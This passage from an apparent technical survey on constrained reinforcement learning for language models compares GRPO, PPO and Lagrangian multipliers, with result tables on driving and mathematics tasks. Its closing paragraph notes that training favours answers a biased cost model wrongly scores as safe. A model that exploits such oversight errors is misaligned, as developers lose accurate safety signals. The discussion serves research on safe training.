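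The penalty for a violation also varies between prompts, and is larger when violations are rare. In a group of 16 answers, a single violation has a normalised cost of nearly 4, while each of eight violations has a normalised cost of about 1. The multiplier can compensate for a penalty that is wrong in the same way for every prompt, because it still responds to the measured violation rate, but one multiplier can't correct a different error for each prompt.

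### Measured effects of separate normalisation

Liu and colleagues trained models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the right format. Over five runs, normalising the two rewards separately raised the average accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 30.2% to 32.8%, and its share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%. When they instead left out the division by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format.

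The largest gain on competition mathematics with a length limit was on the AIME problems, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 23.1% to 29.4% and its share of overlong answers fell from 10.8% to 6.5%. Larger models gained less, and ordinary GRPO was slightly more accurate on a few tests.

Halving the weight on length barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model's answers were too long, because keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better, and with separate normalisation it raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%. A Lagrangian multiplier may similarly need to change a lot before it affects behaviour.

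Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) combined GRPO with changing multipliers in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They argue that normalising the weighted sum lets a change in one multiplier alter the relative weight of all the other signals, because they share a denominator. However, dividing a group's signals by the same number changes how strongly that group's answers affect the update compared with other groups', but leaves the ratio of reward to cost within the group unchanged. They still identify a real practical problem, because a signal that varies little can have little influence on the sum even when its multiplier is high.

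The experiments covered driving plans and school mathematics. The driving score runs from 0 to 1, and a plan scores 0 if, for example, it causes a collision or leaves the road. In the mathematics task, the main reward was for short answers, with constraints on correctness and format.

| Task | PPO with multipliers and a learned value function | GRPO with multipliers, sum normalised | GRPO with multipliers, signals normalised separately |
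|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, real scenes | 0.737 | 0.743 | 0.774 |
| Driving, synthetic scenes | 0.536 | 0.436 | 0.516 |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion parameters | 60.4% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| Mathematics, 3 billion parameters | 64.2% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 89.1% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

Separate normalisation beat normalising the sum in every row. With the sum normalised, the largest model wrote answers less than half as long (120 tokens against 257) and got more of them wrong, so the correctness constraint failed to limit the effect of the reward for brevity. PPO's results show that a value network can still be worth the extra computation, at least for the largest model.

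Separate normalisation also helped when the weights were fixed and tuned by hand. It raised the driving score on real scenes from 0.463 to 0.623, a much larger improvement than with changing multipliers. Differences in scale between the signals probably explain much of the benefit.

Related methods also rescale each signal separately. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reweights rewards by their variance so that training doesn't improve one while worsening the others, and *SafeDojo* (2026) normalises reward and cost separately for robot control. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that normalising rewards separately still weights them implicitly, so conflicting preferences still interfere with one another in a shared update.

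### Which errors carry over?

PPO and GRPO train on newly generated answers, so old replay data is largely a problem for other kinds of agent. The reward and cost models can still become outdated, because the language model starts producing answers unlike those they were trained on. Dai and colleagues collected new answers and trained new reward and cost models in each round.

GRPO uses only final scores, so it has no long bootstrapping chains. The chains in PPO are usually shorter, but a single critic can still be slow to adjust when λ changes. Suppose the critic learns from blended targets with the weight of 0.95 that Moskovitz and colleagues list. Fifty tokens before the end of an answer, three rounds of perfectly fitted targets would remove just over half of the error caused by a change in λ. One-step targets would take about 50 rounds to correct it. Separate critics avoid this delay,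 as they do for cars and robots.

Bias in the cost model carries over in full into training, with or without a critic. Training favours answers that the cost model wrongly scores as safe. In the three rounds of *Safe RLHF*, the cost model correctly classified 96%, 85% and 86% of test answers as safe or harmful. The multiplier also depends on the cost model's scores, so the developer needs fresh human labels to detect the bias.
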